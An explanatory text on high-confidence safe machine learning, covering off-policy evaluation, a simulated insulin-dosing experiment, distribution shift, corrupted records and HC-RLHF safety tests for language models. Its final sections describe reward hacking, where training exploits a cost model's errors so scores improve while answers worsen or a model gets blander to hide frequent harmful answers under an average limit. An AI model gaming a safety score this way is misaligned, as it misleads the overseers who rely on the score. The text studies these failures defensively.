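Because the weights multiply, a few histories can dominate the estimate. Suppose the two policies in the dosing example make 20 decisions per history instead of one. A typical history under the current policy has four high doses and a weight of 3⁴ × 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.001. A history with 20 high doses has a weight of about 3.5 billion.

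The weights have a mean of 1 but a variance of 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million. Even with a million histories, the average weight has a standard error of about 1, so the estimate is useless. A smaller change of policy is much easier to evaluate. If the new policy gives the high dose 25 per cent of the time instead of 60, the variance of the weights after 20 decisions is 0.36.

One partial remedy, per-decision importance sampling, weights each reward using only the decisions made up to that point. It helps most when many rewards come early. Chandak and colleagues warn that when outcomes can depend on the entire history, variance may unavoidably grow exponentially with the history's length.

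The first 2015 paper measured the effect on confidence bounds in the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Across 100,000 histories of 20 decisions each, the weighted return averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was more than a billion. Performance must lie between 0 and 1, and the table shows the 95 per cent lower bounds on it.

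| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---:|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| The paper's new bound | 0.154 |

The bounds of Hoeffding and of Maurer and Pontil are useless here because they depend on the largest possible weighted return, whereas Anderson's depends on the largest observed one. The new bound replaces every weighted return above a cap c with c, then applies a version of Maurer and Pontil's bound. Capping can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the capped expected value is also a lower bound on the true one. Lowering the cap narrows the margin but discards more of the real performance, so the algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. In the mountain-car problem, the best cap was about 100.

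This method made long sequences manageable, but it still needed a lot of data. In a simulation of online advertising with 20 decisions per visitor, Thomas and colleagues needed two million histories to show with 95 per cent confidence that a new policy would get more clicks. The simulation was based on a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, whereas a patient who produces one history a day could never supply that much data.

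### From evaluating policies to improving them

In their second 2015 paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues used these bounds to test new policies before returning them. On the mountain-car problem, their algorithm found a safe improvement with 900 histories when it used the new bound. A version that repeatedly collected data and updated the policy needed as few as 50 histories when it used the bootstrap.

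The algorithm also limited how far a candidate could move from the initial policy. Each candidate mixed the initial policy with a new one. The algorithm chose the proportions by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on part of the data and checks on the rest. The limit was meant to prevent overfitting, but mixing also keeps the weights smaller. With this limit, the guaranteed version needed only 400 histories.

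Later work has reduced the variance in other ways. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) divides the methods into three families: importance sampling, direct methods that predict returns with a learned model, and doubly robust methods that combine the two. A doubly robust method starts from the model's prediction and uses importance sampling to correct its errors. If the action probabilities are known and the model is learned from separate data, the basic version is unbiased even when the model is poor. An extension by Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, often reduced the mean squared error by orders of magnitude, but a more accurate estimate does not by itself provide a valid confidence bound.

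Other researchers have used models to get narrower confidence intervals. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that importance sampling needs too much data for fields such as robotics, and proposes computing approximate bounds by bootstrapping with a learned model of the environment. *PERRY* (2025) combines real histories with synthetic ones. A designer who uses such a method has to check which assumptions about the model its guarantee depends on.

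Chandak and colleagues extended off-policy evaluation beyond averages, which matters for safety because a policy can reduce average harm while making the worst days worse. For any value v, their method adds up the weights of the histories with returns of at most v and divides by the total number of histories. This gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that the new policy's return will be at most v. Bounding this probability at several values of v, with δ divided among the bounds, gives limits on the whole distribution of returns, including its median and worst 5 per cent.

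### The insulin experiment

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, and many inject it before meals. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages health over time. Too much can make it dangerously low, causing confusion, coma or death. A bolus calculator recommends the dose for each meal:

dose = carbohydrates in the meal / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF

A doctor has to adjust the settings CR and CF for each patient, and smaller values generally mean more insulin. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, blood sugar of 150 mg/dL and a target of 108 mg/dL, CR = 10 and CF = 12.5 give a dose of 9.4 units, while CR = 8.5 and CF = 10 give 11.3 units.

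Thomas and colleagues tested a quasi-Seldonian algorithm on adult#003, a virtual patient in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Each simulated day had three meals of random size at random times. They assumed a doctor had proposed a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15, and the calculator drew new values at random from these ranges every day. The best values of CR were near 10, while values near 8.5 often caused low blood sugar.

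The algorithm could choose from 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. The main return penalised the squared distance from 108 mg/dL at each minute, with twice the weight for readings below that target. The second return, r′, penalised only readings below the target. The probability that the algorithm would increase this measure of low blood sugar had to be at most δ, which was set at 5 per cent. The algorithm split δ across 28 bounds, one for each candidate pair and one for the current ranges.

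### Averaging the days inside a range

In this experiment, importance sampling reduces to a simple average. The calculator randomly chooses one pair (CR, CF) each day, and the formula then determines every dose. The weight is therefore a single ratio, regardless of the number of meals. A candidate covers a quarter of the original area, so it chooses each pair inside its range with four times the original probability density. Days whose pair falls inside the range get a weight of 4, and other days get 0.

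Ordinary importance sampling adds up the weighted returns and divides by the total number of days, n. If 25 of 100 days fall inside the range, this gives the plain average of those 25 days. If 30 fall inside by chance, it gives 1.2 times their average, which is a worse estimate.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, removed this source of error. Their estimator multiplies the weights by the known probability of falling inside the range, here 1/4, and divides by k, the number of days that did:

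(1/k) × Σ (1/4 × 4 × r′) = the average of r′ over the k days inside the range.

The estimate is provably unbiased whenever at least one day falls inside. The method works like a randomised trial on a single patient, in which each day's settings are assigned at random and the algorithm compares the results. This makes the problem much easier than the mountain-car problem, and the insulin results are not evidence about long products of weights.

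The main experiment also used a second, imperfect simulation to reduce the variance. For each day, the algorithm subtracted that simulation's prediction from the observed return, then added back the prediction's average over the candidate's range. The errors in the prediction cancel on average, so this does not introduce bias. Without the adjustment, the results were slightly weaker and there were more failures, but the failure rate was still well below 5 per cent.

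### What the algorithm returned

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials. The algorithm began to return solutions with about one month of data and always returned one by about five months. (The supplement equates five months with "roughly 180 days", which is closer to six months.) None of its solutions increased low blood sugar. As in the résumé experiment, 200 trials without a failure at a given amount of data are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent.

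The comparison algorithm chose the candidate with the highest estimated return and had no safety test. With little data, it often chose ranges that increased low blood sugar, even though its objective penalised low readings twice as heavily as high ones. By about 75 days, its failure rate had fallen to 5 per cent or less. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently at about the same time, so the safety test caused little delay. The test was most useful in the first weeks, when a doctor could not have known which of the comparison algorithm's suggestions were safe.

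Under the original ranges, the patient's blood sugar was at or below 70 mg/dL 1.02 per cent of the time, or about 15 minutes a day. Every solution reduced this time. But time at or above 180 mg/dL often rose, because the solutions gave less insulin. The rise was apparently less than 4 per cent of the starting value, and no constraint prohibited it.

### Other constraints and other patients

Thomas and colleagues then changed the definition of harm, with 32 trials for each new version.

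| The new policy must not | Result for adult#003 |
|---|---|
| Increase time at or below 70 mg/dL | Solutions returned, but only with more data; failure rate well below 5 per cent |
| Increase time at or above 180 mg/dL | No Solution Found in every trial |
| Reduce the main return | Solutions returned; constraint satisfied |

The first version needed more data probably because most days contain few readings below 70, whereas the original measure counts every reading below 108.

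All 27 candidates would have either increased time with high blood sugar or reduced the main return, so no acceptable improvement existed, and Thomas and colleagues call NSF the ideal response. However, their published pseudocode never checks that a solution improves the main return, so the algorithm could have returned a candidate that reduced high blood sugar but made the patient worse off overall. It may have returned NSF only because the differences in high blood sugar were too small to establish with a year of data.

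The conflict depends on the starting ranges. With a CR between 20 and 30 and a CF between 5 and 10, the patient began with more of both problems, and the algorithm reduced both.

The researchers repeated all four versions of the constraint on the simulator's ten virtual adults without adjusting the starting ranges for each adult. The failure rate was well below 5 per cent in every case. For eight of the ten, the constraint on high blood sugar usually led to NSF, again because the goals conflicted. Each combination of patient and constraint had only 32 trials, and even 32 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9 per cent, so the consistency across all 40 combinations is stronger evidence than the result for any one of them.

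A later experiment in the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* used a different virtual patient and simglucose, an open-source approximation of an earlier version of the simulator. The algorithm could move a square of settings anywhere within the doctor's range. When the developers first let it choose the square's size too, it overfitted by shrinking the square until only a few days of data fell inside. They then fixed the area at a third of the original. In 100 trials, the algorithm began to return solutions with about 15 days of data, but it needed about 1,000 days to return one in every trial. It never violated the constraint, while the version without a constraint sometimes violated it with up to 100 days of data.

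This test was easier in that the developers calculated the current level of harm from 5,000 simulated days and gave it to the algorithm as a fixed limit. A doctor would have to estimate that level from the patient's records, as the 2019 algorithm does. The starting settings were also very poor, which left plenty of room for improvement. Under the code's scoring rule, they were as harmful on average as blood sugar that stayed at about 57 mg/dL all day.

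### From simulated to real patients

These experiments show that the algorithms can enforce a constraint on a simulated patient, but not that the resulting settings would be safe for a real one. Thomas and colleagues say that nobody should use their algorithm for treatment as it stands. Their calculator ignores insulin still active from earlier injections, and their simulations leave out exercise, which can greatly affect blood sugar. They recommend more realistic simulations before any clinical use.

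A simulated patient responds to insulin by the same rules throughout a trial. A real patient's response can change with illness or activity, so data from earlier months may be a poor guide to later responses.

Collecting the data is also risky. The algorithm learns about a setting only if the patient has tried it or something close to it, so a patient who always uses the same CR and CF provides no evidence about other values. In the main experiment, the calculator varied them at random every day, sometimes choosing values that caused frequent low blood sugar in the simulations. The failure probability δ applies only to the policy returned at the end and does not limit harm during the months of data collection. A doctor would need separate reasons to think that every setting in the original range was safe enough to try.

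## When the data do not represent deployment

The proof of the safety test assumes that the safety data are drawn independently from the distribution the solution will be used on. Future cases must therefore come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and no record may influence or repeat another.

Let g′(θ) be the same average as g(θ), but over the cases that arise after deployment instead of the distribution that produced the safety data. The guarantee for g carries over to g′ only if g′(θ) ≤ 0 whenever g(θ) ≤ 0.

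Suppose a model harms 2 per cent of people in group A and 12 per cent in group B, and the user wants an overall rate below 5 per cent. If 80 per cent of people belong to group A, the overall rate is 4 per cent and the model is acceptable. If the population shifts so that the groups are equal in size, the rate rises to 7 per cent, although the model treats each group as before. The rate exceeds 5 per cent when group B makes up more than 30 per cent of the population.

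More data from the old population would not help, because it would only make the test more reliable about a population that the model no longer serves. With 1,000 records, this model passes a t-test at the 5 per cent level a little under half the time, and with 10,000 it passes more than 99 per cent of the time.

There is a general but loose limit on the damage. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which concerns detecting AI-written passages, proves that a change in the documents raises the probability of a false alert by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. In the example it is 0.3, so the same argument only guarantees a harm rate of at most 34 per cent, while the true rate is 7 per cent.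 The user would also need a justified upper limit on the distance, and the paper notes that a small sample from deployment does not provide one unless the user restricts what the new distribution can be.

Researchers have therefore replaced the assumption that nothing changes with weaker ones, each of which allows one thing to change and holds the rest fixed. The safety data cannot confirm these assumptions, because the same data could be followed by different deployment conditions.

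### A different mix of people

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, allow the share of each group to change but assume that everything else about the cases in each group keeps the same distribution. Their algorithms, called Shifty, multiply each estimate from a member of group t by a weight:

φ(t) = new share of group t / old share of group t

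In the example, records from group A get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and records from group B get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted harm rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 2 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 12 = 7 per cent, so with enough data the model fails the test. The user needs no records from the new population. If a constraint covers only some cases, such as people whose true label is negative, the formula uses the shares among those cases. Shifty calculates these from the overall shares with Bayes' rule.

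The reweighting is importance sampling again, applied to people instead of decisions. Every group in the new population must therefore appear in the data. (The paper's theorem prints this condition as a probability of at least zero, which is always true, but the probability has to be above zero.) Reweighting also makes the estimates noisier. Suppose a better model harms 1 per cent of group A and 5 per cent of group B, for a rate of 3 per cent in the new population. The user would need about 2.2 times as many records from the old population as from the new one to get the same margin of error.

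Some constraints need no correction, such as a limit on the gap between men's and women's error rates. That gap does not depend on how many women apply, because each rate is an average within one sex. The gap can still change if the women who apply differ from before, for example in their racial mix. Giguere and colleagues therefore keep the attribute that defines fairness separate from the attribute whose proportions change.

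Users seldom know the new shares exactly, so Shifty also accepts a range for each group. It computes the upper bound for every mix within the ranges and uses the highest. If group B could make up 20 to 40 per cent of cases, the first model's highest possible rate is 6 per cent, so it should fail. Searching over mixes uses up no extra share of δ, because the bound for the true mix is valid with probability at least 1 − δ and the highest bound is at least as large. For a simple average like this one, a user with no idea of the new mix can set every range to 0 to 100 per cent, which amounts to requiring that each group's own rate meet the limit.

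In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) address the same concern by defining a predictor as fair if its predictions remain stable when the composition of the protected groups changes. They derive guarantees that hold across a range of compositions.

In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the task of predicting whether Black and white adults in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They imposed a fairness constraint on race and changed the proportions of men and women between training and deployment. They ran 25 trials for each amount of training data, with δ at 5 per cent. The standard Seldonian algorithms returned classifiers that were fair on the original population but often unfair after the change. Shifty's failure rate stayed below 5 per cent on both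 populations. Its classifiers were as accurate as the standard ones, but it needed slightly more data to return them. When the user gave only ranges for the new proportions, the pattern was similar, but Shifty often returned NSF for some of the constraints.

With 25 trials, an observed failure rate below 5 per cent means at most one failure, and even zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11 per cent. The difference between Shifty and the standard algorithms is clearer than Shifty's exact failure rate.

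The experiment also could not test the assumption about groups. Giguere and colleagues made the new population by resampling the old one in different proportions, which guaranteed that the assumption held. They did this so that any failure could be attributed to the algorithm. In practice, newcomers to a group may differ from its earlier members. If the second model's harm rate in group B were 10 per cent after the change instead of 5, the overall rate would be 5.5 per cent, not the 3 per cent that reweighting predicts. The safety test could not detect this because its data include none of the newcomers. Giguere and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail if the assumption is wrong for the chosen attribute, or if the true mix falls outside the user's ranges.

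### Harm that appears later and depends on the decision

A model can also change the outcomes that it will be judged on. A bank that approves different applicants will produce different debts and savings two years later. ELF, the algorithm from *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, needs records that include each past prediction, the probability with which the old classifier made it, and the later outcome, or delayed impact. The user sets a minimum τ for a group's average outcome, and the constraint function is

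g(θ) = τ − E[delayed impact under θ, for members of the group].

ELF estimates the second term by importance sampling. Suppose the old classifier approved a certain kind of applicant 50 per cent of the time, and a new one would approve them 80 per cent of the time. Approved applicants later save 4 per cent of their income on average, and rejected ones save 6 per cent. Approvals get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and rejections get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the predicted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 = 4.4 per cent, below the current average of 5 per cent. A bank that required savings not to fall would have to reject the new classifier, even if it predicted repayment better.

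Besides overlap between the two classifiers, ELF assumes that for a given person and prediction, the later outcome has the same distribution whichever classifier made the prediction. This causal assumption is weaker than assuming that outcomes will stay as they were, because it allows the decisions to change. But it can fail when decisions about one person affect others. If a bank starts lending to most of a town instead of a few residents, house prices may rise, and a loan may then do less for each borrower's savings. Data from when the bank lent to only a few residents would not show this effect.

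ELF also assumes that the world stays the same between data collection and deployment, which is less plausible when the outcome takes years to observe. A bank that measures savings after two years has to learn from decisions that are at least two years old. The paper acknowledges that changes could build up over that time and leaves the problem to future work. It also suggests setting τ to the average outcome in the data under the old classifier. But the proof treats τ as a fixed number, so δ does not cover the sampling error in that average.

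The paper's experiment used records of young people in the US foster care system. The classifier predicted from five attributes whether a person would have a full-time job after leaving care. Two constraints required delayed impact to be at least as good as under the old classifier, one for Black people and one for white people, each with δ set to 10 per cent. In 500 trials for each amount of data, ELF never returned an unfair classifier. It returned no classifier with fewer than 1,000 records, and returned one in 91 per cent of trials with 4,096. With 1,000 records its accuracy was 83 per cent, while competing methods exceeded 90 per cent. Those methods enforced common fairness definitions such as demographic parity, and always broke at least one of the two constraints.

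The experiments used data on real people but computed the delayed impact as α times the classifier's prediction plus (1 − α) times random noise, with α = 0.9 in the main experiment. Because the noise has the same average under any classifier, a new classifier meets the constraint for a group exactly when it makes positive predictions for that group at least as often as the old one did. A user who knew the formula could have enforced that condition with an ordinary Seldonian algorithm, without waiting for any outcomes. The experiments therefore show that ELF can enforce the constraint without knowing the formula, and that meeting the common fairness definitions does not guarantee meeting it. They do not test how well ELF's assumptions describe the effects of real decisions on people.

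### An environment that drifts

Some changes happen gradually while the data are being collected. Suppose a policy's harm rate rises steadily from 2 to 6 per cent over a year. The average for the year is 4 per cent, so with enough data the policy passes a test with a 5 per cent limit, even though its harm rate is 6 per cent by the day of the test.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, address this with an algorithm called SPIN, which tests a forecast instead of an average. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of sequential decisions, and a non-stationary one changes over time.) SPIN's test has four steps:

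1. For each past episode, such as one day of treatment, estimate by importance sampling how well the candidate policy would have performed.
2. Fit a curve to these estimates over time and extend it to a future episode.
3. Measure the forecast's uncertainty with the "wild bootstrap", which randomly flips the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the curve, refits the curve, and repeats this many times.
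4. Adopt the candidate only if the lower bound on its future performance is above the upper bound for the existing policy.

Forecasting takes more data than averaging. If a straight line fits evenly spaced data from one year, the estimate for the last day has four times the variance of the year's average, so it needs four times as much data for the same margin. For a forecast half a year ahead, the factor is 13.

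Chandak and colleagues considered assuming only that the environment changes slowly, but proved that this assumption constrains performance too weakly. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and lose 1 per cent of their value with each step into the future, and the probabilities that govern the environment change by a total of 0.001 per episode. Performance can then shift by up to 9.9 per episode on a scale from −100 to 100. After 21 episodes, the possible shift exceeds the width of the scale, so the assumption no longer rules out any level of performance.

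They assume instead that each policy's performance follows a curve of a known general form, plus independent noise. This is weaker than assuming no change, because a horizontal line is one such curve. The assumption excludes sudden jumps, as when a robot is damaged or gets new sensors. The method also excludes changes that the policy's own actions cause, as when a shop's recommendations alter its customers' tastes.

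In one experiment, a simulated recommender system served a user whose interests followed a seasonal cycle. The permitted failure rate was 5 per cent. The table shows how often each algorithm adopted a policy worse than the existing safe one, averaged over 1,000 settings of the algorithm.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that assumes no change | Forecast with no safety test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
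| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The ordinary safety test did worst when change was slow. Fast change makes past results vary more, which widens the confidence intervals, so the algorithm keeps the existing policy more often. Slow change leaves the intervals narrow while the average goes out of date. Assuming a constant environment can therefore be harmful even when the environment changes little from day to day.

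SPIN slightly exceeded the permitted rate at the two higher speeds. Its bounds are valid only in the limit of unlimited data, and it saves data by reusing test data in later tests. When nothing changed, it improved performance less than the ordinary test did, by an average of 0.62 compared with 0.85. At speed 1, it improved performance more, by 0.28 compared with 0.12.

The other experiment simulated a diabetes patient whose sensitivity to insulin varied over time, so that performance did not exactly follow the assumed curve. SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5 per cent, while the ordinary test often failed. But both simulations changed smoothly. Chandak and colleagues recommend checking how well the curve fits before using the method. This check can reveal a poor fit to past data, but it cannot detect a change that happens later, such as the patient falling ill the following week.

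### Corrupted records

Some of the records may be false even if the population and the environment stay the same. An earlier section dealt with labellers who miss harms at a steady rate. A few arbitrary errors, such as those caused by a misread doctor's note or a faulty insulin pump, need different treatment.

For yes-or-no outcomes, if at most k records are false, they can hide at most k harms, so the user can correct for them by adding k to the recorded number of harms before computing the bound. This correction requires many more records when the harm is rare. If one record might be false, the hospital needs about 4,740 malignant tumours with no recorded miss to certify its limit of 0.1 per cent, instead of 2,995.

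Importance sampling makes the problem worse because a large weight can give one record as much influence as thousands of others. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied the worst case, in which someone falsifies records to get a harmful policy approved. They chose this case because protection against it also covers accidental corruption. They found that the safety tests they examined were extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records.

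Ozisik and Thomas's remedy, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the importance weights to limit each record's influence. The user specifies the maximum number of records that could be corrupted and how much distortion is tolerable, and the algorithm computes the cap from these. A lower cap also reduces the influence of genuine records, so the algorithm keeps the existing policy more often. In experiments on a small navigation problem and a diabetes simulation, Panacea made the safety tests more robust if the user chose suitable inputs.

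Panacea assumes that at most k records are false, instead of assuming that every record is true. Users cannot determine k from the data, because a false record may look exactly like a rare but genuine event, and discarding everything unusual would remove the cases that matter most in a safety test. Ozisik and Thomas suggest choosing k using the known error rates of the system that produced the data.

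### Repeated records of the same people

A file can represent the population perfectly and still contain less evidence than its length suggests. Suppose each of 1,000 patients contributes ten records, and any two records from the same patient have correlation ρ. The average of one patient's m records has variance σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m, where σ² is the variance of a single record. Dividing by the variance that independent records would give leads to the **effective sample size**, the number of independent records that would estimate the average equally well:

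effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The table applies this to the 10,000 records. The last column shows how often a solution just over the limit would pass a t-test that treats all the records as independent, with δ at 5 per cent and a normal approximation.

| Correlation within a patient | Effective sample size | Wrongly approved |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5,263 | 12% |
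| 0.5 | 1,818 | 24% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 30% |

Recording the same patients for longer helps only up to a point. If the correlation between measurements from the same patient is 0.5, the effective sample size for 1,000 patients never exceeds 2,000. Similarly, if the hospital's network correctly classifies ten scans of each of 300 tumours, but always gives the same answer for the same tumour, the results support an upper limit on the miss rate of only about 1 in 100. Treating the 3,000 scans as independent would wrongly put that limit below 1 in 1,000.

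The usual proofs require the records to be independent. In ELF's proof, for example, the estimates are independent because each is computed from a single record and the records are independent. The betting bounds described earlier tolerate some dependence, but not between records from the same patient, because a patient who has suffered a harm is often more likely to suffer it again.

If the file identifies the patients, the user can average each patient's estimates and give the test one number per patient. When each patient has ten records, this loses no information about the overall average and gives the t-test the correct margin. If some patients have many more records than others, the result changes meaning, because patients are weighted equally instead of records. The user should also put all of a patient's records on the same side of the split between candidate and safety data.

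This remedy assumes that patients are independent of one another, which is a weaker assumption than independence between records. It can still be false if many patients share a doctor or a faulty device. The user can measure how strongly records from the same doctor resemble each other only if the safety data identify the doctor. Without such labels, the user has to ask the people who collected the data how the records were produced.

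### Checking the assumptions after deployment

Cases from deployment can provide the evidence that safety data lack, but only after the model is in use. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer a request only when they can certify a given level of precision, the share of their answers that are right. In CLINC, a data set of requests to a virtual assistant, 6.25 per cent of the evaluation pool was outside the assistant's scope, compared with 18.18 per cent of the official test set. In a test that raised the out-of-scope share to 30 per cent, the precision of a policy certified on the original mix fell to 0.753. Reweighting with the exact new share restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5 per cent of requests.

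Reweighting cannot help when the correct answers change for the same inputs, because the inputs look the same as before. New labels can help. When such a change affected 5 per cent of cases, they restored precision to 0.913, but the system answered only about half as many requests as before. At 10 per cent, it stopped answering altogether. Small changes were also hard to detect. When the change affected 2.5 per cent of cases, monitoring raised an alarm within 2,000 checked cases only 11.3 per cent of the time.

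Monitoring also detects harm only after it has happened. For the model whose harm rate rose to 7 per cent against a limit of 5, the user needs correct labels for about 820 new cases to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that the model is over the limit. The model will have harmed about 57 of those people. The bank that measures savings after two years won't get even the first of those labels until two years after the new classifier starts making decisions.

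## Applying the test to language models and other pretrained models

For a language model, the solution θ is a fine-tuned model and the data are prompts. The model answers each prompt, and a scoring rule rates how harmful the answer is. If C(x, y) is the harm score of answer y to prompt x, and τ is the highest average score the user will accept, each prompt gives one estimate:

ĝᵢ = C(xᵢ, yᵢ) − τ

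The constraint function g(θ) is then the model's average harm score minus τ.

Testing a language model is in one respect easier than testing an insulin dosing policy, because a developer can have any candidate model answer the held-out prompts and so does not need importance sampling. Scoring the answers is difficult because training requires scores for far more answers than people can read. A second model usually supplies these scores.

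### Training under a cautious constraint

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and further training raises the language model's average reward. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

A single reward mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, which often conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people judge the two separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements, then maximised average reward while holding average cost at or below zero. Their method does not limit the probability that the finished model breaks the constraint.

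HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adds that limit with a safety test that applies Student's t to held-out prompts. On the other prompts, it trains the language model to maximise reward, subject to:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

This is the cautious prediction from candidate selection, adapted to training in small batches. K is four times the t-test's margin for one batch plus twice its margin for the safety data, both in standard deviations. If a batch is the 128 answers that the experiments' four processors generate at each step, K is about 0.5. The safety test's margin, with 4,000 safety prompts and δ at 10 per cent, is only 0.02 standard deviations. A model that meets the training constraint on new prompts will therefore almost always pass.

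The method is quasi-Seldonian because its proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed. The paper also describes a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, but it requires costs with a known range, which raw cost scores lack. The safety test in the published pseudocode also needs correcting, because it compares the average cost with zero instead of τ. This makes no difference when τ is zero, but if τ is −12, a model with an average cost of −5 would wrongly pass.

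### What the experiments measured

The experiments used three small open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. The researchers first fine-tuned each on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, then trained reward and cost models on a public set of human comparisons. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF and with the models before reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of answers to 100 unseen prompts. The table shows how HC-RLHF did against Safe RLHF.

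| Model and criterion | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The advantage in helpfulness is clear for both models, but the advantage in harmlessness is less certain. Two equally harmless models would produce a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 about 6 per cent of the time.

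To check the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 training examples, τ at zero and δ at 10 per cent. Every candidate passed the safety test and had an acceptable average cost on a large held-out set. Thirty runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent, just under the 10 per cent that δ allows. The experiment shows that cautious training worked, but because every candidate was acceptable, it gives no evidence about how often the test would stop an unacceptable model.

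Another experiment used five thresholds on Llama 3.2-3B, with one run each. Safe RLHF met the thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. According to the paper, one run cannot establish a failure rate.

### A harm score without a fixed zero

In both experiments, a model counted as safe if the learned cost model gave its answers a low enough average score. The guarantee applies to that average score, so it covers real harm only to the extent that the cost model measures it.

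One problem is that the scores have no natural zero. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, by making the difference C(x, more harmful answer) − C(x, less harmful answer) large. Subtracting 10 from every score leaves these differences unchanged, so the model fits the comparisons equally well. But the average cost falls by 10, and a language model that failed the test at τ = 0 may now pass.

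Dai and colleagues had avoided this problem. Their annotators also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Extra terms in the training objective pushed the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so a threshold of zero no longer has a clear meaning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains its cost model on safe and unsafe labels alone. Its score is an estimated probability between 0 and 1, so it has the known range that valid confidence bounds require.

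A developer who has only comparisons can still require that a new model be no worse than the current one. Each estimate is then the difference between the scores of the two models' responses to the same prompt, so any constant added to both scores cancels, even if it varies from prompt to prompt.

The cost model also makes mistakes. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, cost models agreed with people 70 to 76 per cent of the time about which of two answers was more harmful, and 85 to 96 per cent of the time about whether an answer was safe. As with the labellers' errors discussed earlier, training can make these errors matter more, because it favours answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. The HC-RLHF paper describes the same effect for rewards, where the learned score rises while the answers get worse.

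Holding out prompts does not protect against this, because the same cost model scores the answers in training and in the test, and it makes the same kinds of mistakes on new prompts. Using a different harm model for the test would help if the two models made different mistakes, but a guarantee about harm as people judge it requires human labels.

### What human labels can correct

The simplest remedy is to have people label the candidate's answers to the safety prompts and test the share they label harmful. This removes the cost model from the test, though developers can still use it in training. Dai and colleagues had people label answers to their evaluation prompts, and the harmful share fell from 53 per cent before training to 2.5 per cent after three rounds. A learned cost can therefore reduce harm that people recognise, at least when developers collect new human judgements between rounds,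 as Dai and colleagues did.

If labels are expensive, people can check a sample and a machine can label the rest. Feng and colleagues, whose correction for a labeller's errors appeared earlier, also worked out when this makes the test more precise than using the human labels alone. Suppose the limit on harmful answers is 5 per cent, people check 1,000 answers and a machine labels another 10,000. By their variance formula, a machine that catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones makes the test about as precise as 1,970 human labels would. A machine that catches 70 per cent and flags 2 per cent makes it only as precise as 640 human labels would, so the developer would do better to use the 1,000 human labels alone.

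Prediction-powered inference averages the machine's labels over the large sample, then adds the average difference between human and machine labels in the checked sample, so it doesn't need to estimate the machine's error rates. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, versions of this method approved safe models more often than their test did. Feng and colleagues accept the lower approval rate because their test shows the user what kind of mistakes the machine makes.

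Human labels have errors too. Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another on safety only 67 per cent of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a developer who knows the annotators' error rates can use them to correct the machine's measured error rates, provided the annotators' errors and the machine's are independent.

### Severe answers behind a good average

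Even if the cost model is accurate, a limit on the average cost can allow some very harmful answers. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's answers have a cost of −10 and 5 per cent have a cost of +50. The average is −7, well below a limit of zero, although one answer in twenty is very harmful. The model could even give harmful answers more often and stay under the limit by making its harmless answers blander, which would lower their cost.

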